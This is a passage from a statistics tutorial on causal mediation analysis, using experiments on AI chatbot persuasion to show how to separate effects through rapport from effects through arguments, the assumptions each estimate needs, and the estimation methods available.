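| Reference interaction | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] | 2 | Those features work better with the rapport that even the old model evokes |
| Mediated interaction | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 1 | They work better still with the new model's extra rapport |
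| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 2 | The extra rapport, which would have this effect even with the old model |

The mediated interaction is the one point missing from the sum of Pearl's two effects. It requires both the new model's other features and its extra rapport, so it doesn't clearly belong to either the direct or the indirect effect. Adding it to the pure indirect effect gives a split of 5 points direct and 3 indirect, and counting it as direct gives 6 and 2.

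In the table, rapport accounts for 2 of the 8 points (25%) if we count only the pure indirect effect, 3 points (37.5%) if we add the mediated interaction, and 5 points (62.5%) if we also add the reference interaction. The last share is the part of the advantage that would disappear if nobody felt any rapport with either model. All three shares are arithmetically correct, so someone could make rapport seem minor or dominant by choosing which one to quote.

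The 62.5% also depends on using zero as the reference level. At a rapport of 4, the decomposition becomes 5 + 0 + 1 + 2, and the share that would disappear falls to 37.5%. At a rapport of 10, the new model keeps its whole advantage, so the share is zero. If hardly anyone in the experiment felt rapport near 0 or 10, the figures for those levels rely on the equation holding where there are few data to test it.

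Shares are even harder to interpret when the channels work in opposite directions. Pearl describes a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots. If a new model's better evidence added 10 points and its overfamiliar manner subtracted 2, the total would be 8 and rapport's share would be −25%. Reporting the effects in points avoids this problem.

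Most of these disagreements would disappear without the interaction. If the equation had no 0.5TR term, the total effect would be 5 points, 3 direct and 2 indirect, regardless of which arm was the reference or what level of rapport the evaluator chose.

### Interventional effects and Miles's objection

VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and Robins proposed another kind of effect in 2014, which avoids asking what one person's rapport would have been with the other model. Let G(t) be a level of rapport drawn at random from those that people with the same pre-treatment characteristics would feel with model t. The interventional indirect effect is

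E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

Everyone talks with the new model, but each person's level of rapport is drawn at random, in one case from the levels that the new model evokes and in the other from those that the old model evokes. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, earlier worked with nearly the same effects and insisted that researchers explain how someone could carry out the interventions they describe.

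Interventional effects became popular because researchers can estimate them even when there is a treatment-induced confounder, which usually rules out estimating the natural effects. In the running example, the interventional indirect effect is 3, the same as the natural indirect effect with the new model in place, because a point of rapport has the same effect on everyone who talks with a given model.

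Miles objects that an indirect effect should be zero whenever the mediator transmits no effect in any individual, but the interventional effect can be nonzero in that case. Suppose an AI persuasion study has two groups of equal size. The new model raises the first group's rapport from 4 to 8, but their attitudes don't depend on rapport. The second group's rapport is 4 with either model, though each extra point would move their attitudes by 3 points with the new model. The new model changes nobody's attitude through rapport, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

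Each lottery pools rapport scores from both groups. Average rapport is 6 in the new model's lottery and 4 in the old model's, so people in the second group gain 2 points of rapport on average and their ratings rise by 6 points. The first group's ratings don't change. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 3 points, as in the running example, even though the new model changes no one's rating through rapport.

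If the evaluator had recorded each person's group beforehand, the draws would have come from within that group and the effect would correctly have been zero. Miles's proof uses a case where this is impossible because the groups differ in an unmeasured factor that affects a treatment-induced confounder.

VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that such cases arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because they require that nobody whose mediator changes also responds to it. Complete separation does seem unlikely in a persuasion experiment, but Miles shows that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even without it. Suppose the two groups make up 45% of participants each, and the new model also raises rapport from 4 to 8 in the remaining 10%. These people distrust chatbots they find charming, so they lose 1 point of attitude for every point of rapport. The natural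 indirect effect is then −0.4 points, while the interventional effect is +2.75.

Defenders of interventional effects can reply that these effects measure what would happen if policymakers changed the distribution of the mediator. Policymakers often want to know this and don't need to know what happened inside each person. Miles accepts this use, for instance in research on health disparities, where the question may be how much a gap would narrow if a disadvantaged group had the same access to care as an advantaged one.

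The reply holds if the policy works like the lottery, but removing warmth from a chatbot may not work that way. In the example with two equal groups, a developer who removed the new model's extra warmth would return the first group's rapport to 4 and leave the second group's unchanged. Nobody's attitude would change, so the predicted loss of 3 points would be wrong. The interventional figure would be right for a redesign that spread the new model's levels of rapport across people regardless of who had felt them before. An evaluator who reports this figure should describe the policy it represents and not call it the amount that passed through rapport.

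### When rapport leads people to hear more arguments

When there are several mediators, one may change another. For example, when rapport keeps people talking, some of the AI's influence runs from the model to rapport, then to claims, and then to the attitude. An effect along a specified route like this is called a path-specific effect.

The 8 points could also have arisen without interaction. In this example, the new model raises rapport by 2 points. Each point of rapport directly adds 1 point to the rating and keeps people talking long enough to hear 2 more claims. The new model also makes 6 extra claims for other reasons, and every claim adds half a point to the rating.

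| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport only | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Claims only | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Rapport, then claims | 2 × 2 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Neither | remainder | 1 |

If the evaluator assigns every effect that begins with rapport to the relationship channel, that channel gets 4 points and the argument channel gets 3. If the evaluator instead assigns every effect that reaches people as a claim to the argument channel, that channel gets 5 points and the relationship channel gets 2. The choice reverses the ranking of the channels for the same conversations. An evaluator who analyzes each mediator separately and adds the results will count the shared path twice and get 4 + 5 = 9 points of indirect effect from a total of 8.

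The choice should again depend on the purpose of the analysis. A developer who wants to know what would happen without the extra rapport should include its effect on the number of claims, which gives an expected loss of 4 points. Someone studying whether people responded to argument or rapport may prefer to count the extra claims as argument. Reporting the shared path on its own line lets readers calculate either estimate.

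Interaction makes this more complicated. If M is rapport and N is the number of claims heard, the outcome is Y(a, M(b), N(c, M(d))), where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. Changing a letter from 0 to 1 switches on one path: a for the path through neither mediator, b for the path through rapport alone, c for the path through claims alone, and d for the path through both. Going from the old model to the new one means changing all four letters, which can be done in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.

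Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) show in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that each order is a valid decomposition of the total effect, and that the orders can all give different numbers when there is interaction. To keep the results manageable, they suggest averaging across the decompositions, concentrating on the effects of most interest, or merging the shared path with one of the mediators. Merging is the simplest choice for an evaluator who wants only to compare argument with rapport. Pearl also found that data cannot in general isolate a route such as the one from rapport to claims, even when researchers have measured every common cause.

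All 24 decompositions assume that rapport affects the number of claims, not the reverse. In a conversation, both probably happen. A good early answer can make someone like the AI more, and liking it can keep them talking long enough to hear more claims. Daniel and colleagues' method does not cover cases where the direction is uncertain. The rapport questions asked halfway through the conversation can help settle the order.

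Interventional effects are another option. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* estimated how much the risk of diabetes in pregnancy would fall if women who had experienced adversity had the same distribution of body mass index, or of depression, as women with little adversity. It estimated a separate effect through each mediator, plus a remainder due to the mediators' dependence on and interaction with each other. An evaluator could estimate separate effects through rapport and claims in the same way, although Miles's objection would still apply.

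### Matching the question to the effect

The values below come from the equation with interaction, except for the last row, which uses the example with two mediators.

| Evaluation question | Effect to estimate | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much further does the new model move attitudes? | Total effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | 8 |
| How much of that advantage would remain if the new model evoked only the old one's rapport? | Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 5 |
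| How much persuasion would the new model lose without its extra rapport? | Natural indirect effect, new model in place | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | 3 |
| How much would the old model gain from the new one's rapport? | Natural indirect effect, old model in place | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 2 |
| What advantage would remain if everyone felt the same rapport? | Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | 3 at m = 0, 5 at m = 4 |
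| How much of the advantage would disappear if nobody felt any rapport? | Portion eliminated | Total effect − controlled direct effect at 0 | 5 |
| What would happen if people who use the new model drew their rapport from its own distribution instead of the old model's? | Interventional indirect effect | E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))] | 3 |
| How much influence arises because rapport leads people to hear more claims? | Path-specific effect | Change d from 0 to 1 in Y(a, M(b), N(c, M(d))) | 2 |

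## Checking the assumptions behind an indirect effect

Nobody can observe the in-between outcome Y(1, M(0)), so an evaluator estimating natural effects has to use other people's outcomes as substitutes. For participants who would feel a rapport of 4 with the old model, the obvious substitutes are people who talked with the new model and happened to feel a rapport of 4. The assumptions of mediation analysis are the conditions under which this substitution is fair.

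### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can estimate natural effects under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. X stands for what the evaluator measured about each person before the conversation, such as their starting attitude, and t and t′ can each be either model. The assumption has two parts:

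- Among people with the same X, the assigned model is independent of M(t) and Y(t′, m).
- Among people with the same X who talked with the same model t, M(t) is independent of Y(t′, m).

Random assignment guarantees the first part, that the people assigned to the two models don't differ systematically in how they would respond to either. The second part requires rapport to be as good as random among similar people who talked with the same model. This means that those who felt more rapport would have rated the policy no differently from the rest if everyone's rapport had been equal.

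Randomizing the AI does not randomize who feels rapport, so agreeableness, the confounder in the earlier example, would violate the second part of the assumption. A participant's mood or interest in the policy would also violate it if it influenced both her rapport and her final rating.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One newscast presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the second newscast reduced tolerance for the Klan by making viewers care more about public order. But conservative students may care more about public order and, in some cases, have more sympathy for such groups, whichever newscast they see. This would hide an indirect effect, because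 the students most concerned about order would seem more tolerant than their concern alone would make them. Confounding can also make an indirect effect appear where none exists.

### A case where rapport has no effect

Let U be a person's agreeableness, which the evaluator has not measured, and let e be everything else that makes people differ in rapport. U and e are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The truth is:

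R = 4 + 2T + U + e

Y = 50 + 8T + 2U + noise

Rapport does not appear in the second equation, so the indirect effect is 0 and all 8 points are direct. But agreeable people feel more rapport and also give higher ratings. Within each arm, the covariance of rapport and rating is 2, and the variance of rapport is 1 + 1 = 2, so a regression of the rating on the model and rapport gives rapport a coefficient of 2/2 = 1. The new model raises rapport by 2 points, so the estimated indirect effect is 2 × 1 = 2 and the estimated direct effect is 6. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the two estimates add up to the correct total of 8.

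A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval for the indirect effect but leave it centered on the same wrong value. If the noise has a variance of 14, the 95% interval would typically run from about 1.4 to 2.6 with 400 participants and from about 1.9 to 2.1 with 10,000.

If the evaluator measured agreeableness perfectly and added it to the regression, the coefficient of rapport would fall to 0. But real questionnaires measure traits with error. If the agreeableness score equals U plus an error that also has a variance of 1, the coefficient falls only to 0.67 and the indirect effect to 1.3. Two-thirds of the bias remains even though the evaluator controlled for the right trait.

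Rapport and attitude can also be correlated because the attitude changed first. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an assistant argued against the budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. Participants made their final decision before they filled in the trust scales. Trust predicted persuasion, but persuasion may have raised the trust ratings. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments asked the questions in the same order and have the same weakness. Cintron (2026) discusses how several causal models of the same three variables can be statistically equivalent, so a model in which trust changes attitudes may fit the data no better than one in which attitudes change trust.

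### Overlap and the meaning of a rapport score

Sequential ignorability comes with an overlap condition, which requires that each level of rapport have some chance of occurring with each model for every kind of person described by the covariates X. Without overlap, the evaluator may have no suitable stand-ins for some people, even if there is no confounding.

Suppose a fifth of the people who dislike chatbots feel no rapport with the old model, while nobody in that group scores below 2 for rapport with the new one. A regression will still produce a prediction for someone who dislikes chatbots, talked with the new model and felt no rapport. It does so by extending the line from people who scored 2 or more, and the study has no data to check whether the line continues that way. Adding more traits to X makes this problem worse, because each group of similar people becomes smaller. An evaluator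 may have to accept some risk of confounding to keep enough overlap.

Writing Y(t, m) also assumes that a person's rating depends on how much rapport she feels but not on how she came to feel it. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) treats this as a separate part of the consistency assumption. If someone would feel a rapport of 4 with the old model, then Y(1, M(0)) must equal Y(1, 4) for her.

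A participant might give a rapport score of 6 because she felt the model understood what she said about her job or because it flattered her. If flattery makes her less critical and feeling understood does not, the same score leads to two different ratings, so Y(1, 6) has no single value. This matters for experiments that try to raise rapport directly. The warm assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* opened by praising the participant's question and added emojis. Rapport raised this way may affect people differently from rapport that comes from a new model's helpful answers. Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring separately how flattered and how understood participants feel.

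### The cross-world condition

Pearl's version of the assumptions requires Y(t, m) to be independent of M(t*), given X, where t and t* may be different models. Among people with the same X, the rapport someone would feel with the old model must therefore not help predict the rating she would give after talking with the new one at a fixed level of rapport. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because she talks with the new model in one world and the old model in the other. Imai and colleagues also require this independence, since t and t′ in their assumption may differ. They show that the two versions are equivalent when researchers have randomized the treatment and want to estimate the indirect effect with either model in place.

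No study design can guarantee cross-world independence, as Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*. One ideal experiment could show how much rapport people feel with the old model. Another could set rapport at each level and show how people rate the policy after talking with the new model. Neither would show how a person's rapport with the old model relates to that same person's ratings after talking with the new one. According to Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, the condition can fail even when the treatment affects no confounder. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes it as the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions.

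*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reviews a proposal by Robins and Thomas Richardson that avoids assumptions connecting two incompatible worlds. Researchers imagine splitting the treatment into two components that could be changed separately. A chatbot might be split into its tone, which affects rapport, and its content, which affects attitudes by other routes. The indirect effect is then the effect of changing the tone alone, and is called a separable effect. This approach requires that tone change attitudes only through rapport and that content not change rapport. The second condition fails if people like a model because it explains things well.

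### When rapport affects people differently

Cross-world independence can fail simply because people differ. Suppose an evaluator runs two flawless experiments. The first randomizes the AI and shows that the new model raises rapport by 2 points on average. The second sets rapport directly and shows that each extra point adds 1 point to the rating on average. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 2. But the participants might be of two kinds:

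| | Effect of the AI on rapport | Effect of each point of rapport on the rating | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As in Miles's objection to interventional effects, the AI builds rapport only with people whose attitudes don't depend on it, so rapport changes no one's mind. Here the problem affects an ordinary calculation that combines two good experiments.

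Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, gives the general rule:

average indirect effect = product of the two average effects + covariance of the two effects

In the table, the covariance is −2, which cancels the product of 2. The error can matter even if the two halves of the sample are less sharply divided. If the effects vary as much as they do in the table but have a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −1 and the true indirect effect is 1, half the estimate. With a correlation of +0.5, the true indirect effect is 3.

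The estimated indirect effect can also have the wrong sign. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, construct a population in which the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the indirect effect is −0.2. This happens because the mediator raises the outcome only in people whose mediator the treatment doesn't change.

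Neither experiment reveals the covariance, because neither measures both effects in the same person. Glynn suggests using pre-treatment characteristics to divide the sample into groups within which the effects are likely to vary less. If a question asked beforehand had identified the two halves in the table, the evaluator would have multiplied 4 by 0 in one half and 0 by 2 in the other, and found no indirect effect in either. Prior attitudes to chatbots are a sensible characteristic to try first, since they may influence both how much rapport people feel and how much it affects them.

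### When the AI changes a confounder

Measuring more traits beforehand cannot correct for a confounder that the AI itself changes. Engagement is probably one, because a model that holds people's attention may give them more time both to warm to it and to hear its arguments.

Let L be the number of turns a participant takes, and suppose that the following equations describe cause and effect:

L = 5 + 3T + variation between people (variance 4)

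R = 1.5 + 0.5T + 0.5L + variation between people (variance 1)

Y = 45 + 3T + L + R + noise

Mean rapport is again 4 with the old model and 6 with the new one, and the total effect is again 8. Each point of rapport adds 1 point to the rating, so the true indirect effect through rapport is 2.

Both standard analyses give the wrong indirect effect. If the evaluator ignores engagement, its influence is attributed to rapport, so rapport's estimated effect on the rating is twice its true size and the estimated indirect effect is 4. If the evaluator includes turns in both regressions, the estimated effect of rapport on the rating is correct, but the model's estimated effect on rapport shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, because most of the extra rapport came from the longer conversation. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.5.

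An evaluator could recover the 2 points by taking rapport's effect on the rating from a regression that includes turns and the model's effect on rapport from one that leaves them out. This works only because the equations contain no interactions. If a point of rapport affects the rating more in a long conversation, the in-between outcome combines the number of turns a person takes with the new model and the rapport she would feel after a conversation of a different length with the old one. To calculate its average, the evaluator would have to know whether the people who talk longest with the new model would also have talked longest with the old one. Each person has only one of these conversations, so the evaluator can't learn this even from a perfect record of engagement.

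Statisticians call a variable like engagement a "recanting witness", because it would need its new-model value along one path and its old-model value along another. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, even if researchers measure the recanting witness, they cannot identify the natural indirect effect without further assumptions. Without those assumptions, no amount of data would determine its value. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) warns that the usual regression method gives no sign of the problem.

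Robins showed that researchers can identify the natural effects if the treatment's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator. Imai and colleagues note that critics have called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". It fails whenever the model's direct effect on a person depends on the level of rapport, as in the earlier example.

Otherwise, the evaluator can ask a different question, such as how much influence passes through rapport without first passing through engagement. The correct answer to that question is 0.5 points, and the 2014 paper shows that researchers can identify a path-specific effect of this kind. The evaluator can also use interventional effects, although their direct and indirect versions don't sum to the total effect (*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, 2026). An evaluator who needs only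 the effect of the whole relationship channel can treat turns and rapport as one joint mediator, which accounts for 5 of the 8 points here. Some of those 5 points may come from the extra claims that people heard because they stayed longer.

Controlled direct effects are easier to identify, though they have no matching indirect effect. In this example, the new model would keep a 6-point advantage if everyone felt the same rapport, with 3 points coming from its other features and 3 from longer conversations. The evaluator can estimate this by measuring engagement, finding rapport's effect on the rating, and subtracting that effect from each person's rating before comparing the arms. Holding the number of turns constant as well would give 3 points, because it would remove the effect of longer conversations. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) note in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome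 Tests of Causal Mechanisms* that the assumption behind the controlled direct effect allows for measured confounders that the treatment has changed.

### The dispute over mediation analysis

Problems like these led Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, to warn psychologists against expecting easy answers. They agreed that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased and that experiments are an improvement, but argued that even experiments can't overcome certain threats that arise only or mainly in the study of mediation. For example, instructing a model to be friendlier may also change how competent it seems. The instruction may also build rapport with different people than the new model does.

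The 2011 paper by Imai, Keele and colleagues acknowledges that randomizing both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify an indirect effect, but it calls the study of causal mechanisms "too important to abandon". It argues that most research relies on some untestable assumption, so researchers should state the assumption, estimate the effect under it, and calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn the result. They should also look for designs that need weaker assumptions.

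The paper applies this approach to an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on news about immigration. A story that emphasized the costs of immigration and pictured a Hispanic immigrant raised the probability that people wanted less immigration by 0.195. Under sequential ignorability, 0.105 of that, or about 54%, passed through anxiety. People who are generally more fearful may have been both more anxious and more opposed to immigration. The sensitivity analysis can handle this kind of pre-treatment confounder. But the story may have convinced people that immigration is costly, which could have made them anxious. That belief would be a treatment-induced confounder, which this sensitivity analysis doesn't cover. An AI's arguments could create the same problem for a study of rapport.

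The defenders are right that untestable assumptions are common, and if evaluators stopped studying mechanisms, they could not answer questions that developers and regulators need answered. But a report should present the 54% with less confidence than the total effect of 0.195, because the total effect relies on random assignment, while the 54% relies on a claim about who became anxious and why.

### Why a change in rapport is not evidence of mediation

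Some skeptics prefer to simply check whether the treatment changes the mediator, which Blackwell and colleagues call an intermediate outcome test. They reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals and found that 161 tested a causal mechanism. About 40% of those used an intermediate outcome test, and only 10% used formal mediation analysis. In a persuasion study, this test would mean showing that the new model raises rapport and concluding that rapport helps explain its 8-point advantage.

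Blackwell and colleagues proved that this conclusion doesn't follow. When the treatment, mediator and outcome each take two values and random assignment is the only assumption, the possible indirect effects always include positive values, negative values and zero, even with unlimited data. The treatment's effect on the mediator doesn't show whether the mediator affects the outcome in the people whose mediator changed.

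In one of the reanalyzed experiments, about 500 students in Santiago either toured a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship or did not. The visit increased the share of students with strong negative emotions by 46 percentage points and the share with strong support for democratic institutions by 15 points. The estimated indirect effect through negative emotions ranges from −22 to +80 points, so these increases don't establish that emotion explains any of the rise in support.

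Finding no average change in the mediator doesn't rule out mediation either. Suppose a warm model raises rapport by 2 points in half the participants and lowers it by 2 points in the other half. In the first group, each point gained raises agreement by 1 point, and in the second, each point lost does the same. The average effect on rapport is zero, but the change in rapport raises everyone's agreement by 2 points.

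The test becomes more useful if the new model lowers nobody's rapport, an assumption that Blackwell and colleagues call monotonic mediator response. With two-valued measures, the indirect effect then can't be larger in size than the effect on the mediator. If the new model increases the share of people who feel high rapport by 1 percentage point, that increase can change support for the policy by at most 1 point. If it increases the share by 20 points, the indirect effect could be anywhere between −20 and +20 points. A small change in rapport can therefore rule out a large indirect effect, but no change in rapport, however large, is enough to show that one exists.

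Researchers can test the assumption that the AI lowers no one's rapport by estimating its effect on rapport in many subgroups. A real negative effect in any subgroup shows that the assumption is false, but finding none doesn't prove it true, because opposite effects may cancel out within a subgroup. Researchers have reason to expect the assumption to fail in persuasion studies, since the bot's sunny manner put off some people in the DebunkBot transcripts. Similar doubts apply to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tested an exercise in which people played a language model in training. The exercise improved AI literacy but did not significantly change trust in AI, and it had no significant indirect effect on persuasion through either. The result for trust would be stronger evidence against mediation if we knew that the exercise hadn't raised trust in some people and lowered it in others.

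An evaluator can also test whether rapport explains the whole effect. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) develops tests of the hypothesis that a treatment works only through a particular mediator or set of mediators. If the new model changes the attitudes of people whose rapport would be the same with either model, it must affect attitudes through something other than rapport. The method gives a minimum for the share of these people whose attitudes change. It could show that rapport isn't the whole explanation without estimating how much rapport contributes, but it too relies on assumptions about how the treatment affects the mediator.

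### Warning signs

A study that shows none of these signs may still violate the assumptions, because several of them concern things that no one can observe.

| Failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The arms are no longer comparable | More people drop out of one arm, or those who remain differ in their starting attitudes |
| Something unmeasured influences both rapport and attitude | The estimated effect of rapport changes noticeably when the evaluator adds traits measured before the conversation |
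| The attitude changed before rapport did | Participants rated rapport only after giving their final attitude, or the two influenced each other from turn to turn |
| There is too little overlap | Within some group, levels of rapport that are common with one model are rare or absent with the other |
| The same rapport score means different things | The models win people over in different ways, such as flattery and helpful answers |
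| The people whose rapport changes respond to it differently | Both the AI's effect on rapport and the link between rapport and attitude vary with the same pre-treatment trait |
| The AI has changed a confounder | Turns, minutes or claims heard differ between the arms and predict both rapport and attitude |
| A change in rapport is mistaken for mediation | The study shows that the AI raised rapport but gives no evidence that rapport changed attitudes |
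| A zero average effect hides opposite changes | Rapport rises in some subgroups and falls in others |

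## Estimating indirect effects from measured mediators

An evaluator who assumes sequential ignorability still has to choose a method for estimating indirect effects from ratings and transcripts. These methods differ mainly in how accurate their statistical models have to be. The simplest assume that every relationship is linear, while the newest can still work if one of their models is wrong.

None of these methods removes unmeasured confounding. In the earlier example, where unmeasured agreeableness raised both rapport and ratings, every method here that estimates an indirect effect would give about 2 points, although the true effect is zero.

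### Baron and Kenny's steps and the product of coefficients

The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the classic procedure in 1986. To apply it to rapport, an evaluator must show that the AI changes attitudes, that it changes rapport, and that rapport predicts attitudes when the regression also includes the assigned AI. Adding rapport should also shrink the AI's coefficient. If that coefficient falls to zero, researchers call the mediation complete.

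These steps test for mediation without estimating its size, and they can miss it when channels work in opposite directions. If a model's evidence adds 5 points and its overfamiliar manner subtracts 5, the total effect is zero and the procedure stops at the first step.

The product of coefficients gives an amount. The evaluator fits two regressions, usually with pre-treatment measures added to both:

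R = β₀ + β₁T + error

Y = γ₀ + γ₁T + γ₂R + error

The indirect effect is β₁ × γ₂, the AI's effect on rapport times rapport's effect on the rating. The direct effect is γ₁. Because the product of two estimates often has a lopsided distribution, researchers usually get its confidence interval by bootstrapping. They resample their participants with replacement, recalculate the product, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

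The second regression assumes that a point of rapport has the same effect with either model. In the running example, Y = 50 + 3T + R + 0.5TR, a point of rapport adds 1 point with the old model and 1.5 with the new one. If the arms are the same size and rapport varies equally in both, the regression averages the two and gives 1.25. The estimated indirect effect is then 2.5 points and the estimated direct effect is 5.5. Neither of the two correct splits gives these values, since one has an indirect effect of 3 and a direct effect of 5, and the other has 2 and 6.

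Adding an interaction term, γ₃TR, fixes this:

natural indirect effect, new model in place = β₁(γ₂ + γ₃) = 2 × 1.5 = 3

natural indirect effect, old model in place = β₁γ₂ = 2 × 1 = 2

natural direct effect = γ₁ + γ₃ × mean rapport with the old model = 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

The interaction is easy to leave out by accident. *A Tutorial on Conducting Mediation Analysis with Exposure Mixtures* (2025) prints code for CMAverse, an R package for mediation analysis, with the setting "EMint = FALSE", which turns the interaction off. That suits the tutorial's example, but anyone who copied the line for the running example would get 2.5. Including the interaction widens the confidence interval.

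### Simulating the in-between outcome

Multiplying coefficients works less well when the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as signing a petition. Logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, measures effects in log odds, and the same change in log odds shifts the probability of signing more for someone who starts at 50% than for someone who starts at 95%. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) lists three faults of the traditional approach: it has this difficulty with nonlinear models, it does not define a mediation effect independently of a particular statistical model, and it provides no way to state the key assumption.

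Their alternative is to simulate the outcomes that nobody can observe:

1. Fit one model that predicts rapport from the assigned AI and the pre-treatment measures, and another that predicts signing from the AI, rapport and the same measures.
2. For each participant, use the first model to draw levels of rapport that the person might feel with the old AI, and others that they might feel with the new one.
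3. Put the old AI's rapport into the second model with the AI set to "new". This simulates the in-between outcome Y(1, M(0)). Simulate the two ordinary outcomes in the same way.
4. Average each outcome over all draws and participants, then take the differences.
5. Bootstrap the whole procedure to get confidence intervals.

If 40% of people would sign with the new AI, 34% with the new AI but the old one's level of rapport, and 25% with the old AI, the indirect effect through rapport is 6 percentage points (40 − 34) and the direct effect is 9 (34 − 25). The statistical models of rapport and signing can be of any type that allows simulation, but both have to be correct.

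*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators: A Simulation Approach* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) extends the method to several mediators, simulated in causal order. For example, an evaluator would first simulate how many turns a person takes, and then how much rapport they feel after that many turns. Zhou and Wodtke recommend at least 1,000 draws per participant.

An earlier analysis of the immigration news experiment had attributed about 54% of the effect to anxiety. A reanalysis included the belief that immigration is harmful as an earlier mediator that could itself cause anxiety. The story reduced support for immigration by about 0.45 standard deviations. Anxiety that did not come from the belief accounted for 0.06 of this in a model without interactions and 0.04, or about 10%, in a model with them. The second estimate's confidence interval included zero. Paths that began with the belief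 accounted for 0.13 in both models. The two analyses measured the outcome differently, so the fall from 54% to 10% isn't due only to how the belief was modeled. Still, the anxiety result depended on choices that the experiment couldn't settle.

Zhou and Wodtke also offer a version that replaces the regression models with neural networks, which can learn relationships of almost any shape. Existing evidence suggests it is accurate with 16,000 or more people, so they didn't use it for the immigration experiment, which had only 354.

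Several packages now make these analyses easier. *Causal Mediation Analysis* (Wodtke and Zhou, 2026), a textbook for social scientists, covers traditional and machine-learning methods and has accompanying software for Stata and R. Stata's *mediate* command handles continuous, yes-or-no and count variables as mediators or outcomes.

### Weighting

An evaluator can also avoid modeling attitudes altogether. Suppose 1,000 people talk with each model and their rapport is either low or high:

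| Rapport | Old model | New model | Weight | New model after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| High | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |

After weighting, the people who talked with the new model have the same distribution of rapport as those who talked with the old one. Suppose the average final rating in the new-model arm is 56 among people with low rapport and 63.5 among those with high rapport, and the arm's overall average is 62 before weighting and 59 after. The weighted average estimates the in-between outcome. If the old model's average is 54, the direct effect is 59 − 54 = 5 points and the indirect effect is 62 − 59 = 3.

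When the arms are the same size, the weight is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that a person with this level of rapport and these pre-treatment traits talked with the new model. For low rapport, p is 200/800, or 0.25, so the weight is 3. With a finer rapport scale and many traits, the evaluator has to estimate p with a correctly specified statistical model.

Weighting doesn't use an equation for the rating, so there is no risk of omitting an interaction between the AI and rapport. It works badly when there is little overlap. If only 10 of the 1,000 people who talked with the new model felt low rapport, each would count as 60 people, and a few unusual answers could determine the result.

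### Robust and machine-learning estimators

A robust estimator uses both an outcome model and weights. It predicts how people in the old-model arm would have rated the policy if they had talked with the new model but felt the same rapport as they did with the old one. It then corrects these predictions using the weighted average error of the same outcome model in the new-model arm, where the evaluator can compare predictions with real ratings.

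Suppose the outcome model is wrong and predicts 60 for everyone who talks with the new model. In the weighting example, the errors are −4 for people with low rapport and +3.5 for people with high rapport. Their weighted average is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 3.5 = −1, so the corrected estimate is 59, which is right. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, the errors average zero and the estimate is again 59, so the estimate can be wrong only if both the weights and the predictions are wrong.

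Statisticians call the standard estimator triply robust because it uses a third model, which predicts who receives the treatment, and requires two of the three models to be correct. In a randomized experiment, the evaluator knows the probability of assignment, so only one of the other two models has to be correct. *Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis* (Qi and Zhang, 2026) proposes an estimator that is valid under a wider range of model conditions.

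With double machine learning, the evaluator can use flexible algorithms to estimate the predictions and weights. The evaluator fits the algorithms on some participants and applies them to others, then swaps the groups, so that no one's prediction comes from a model fitted to their own data. *Causal machine learning for high-dimensional mediation analysis using interventional effects* (2025) develops estimators of this kind for interventional effects with many mediators. These estimators could suit transcripts coded for dozens of features.

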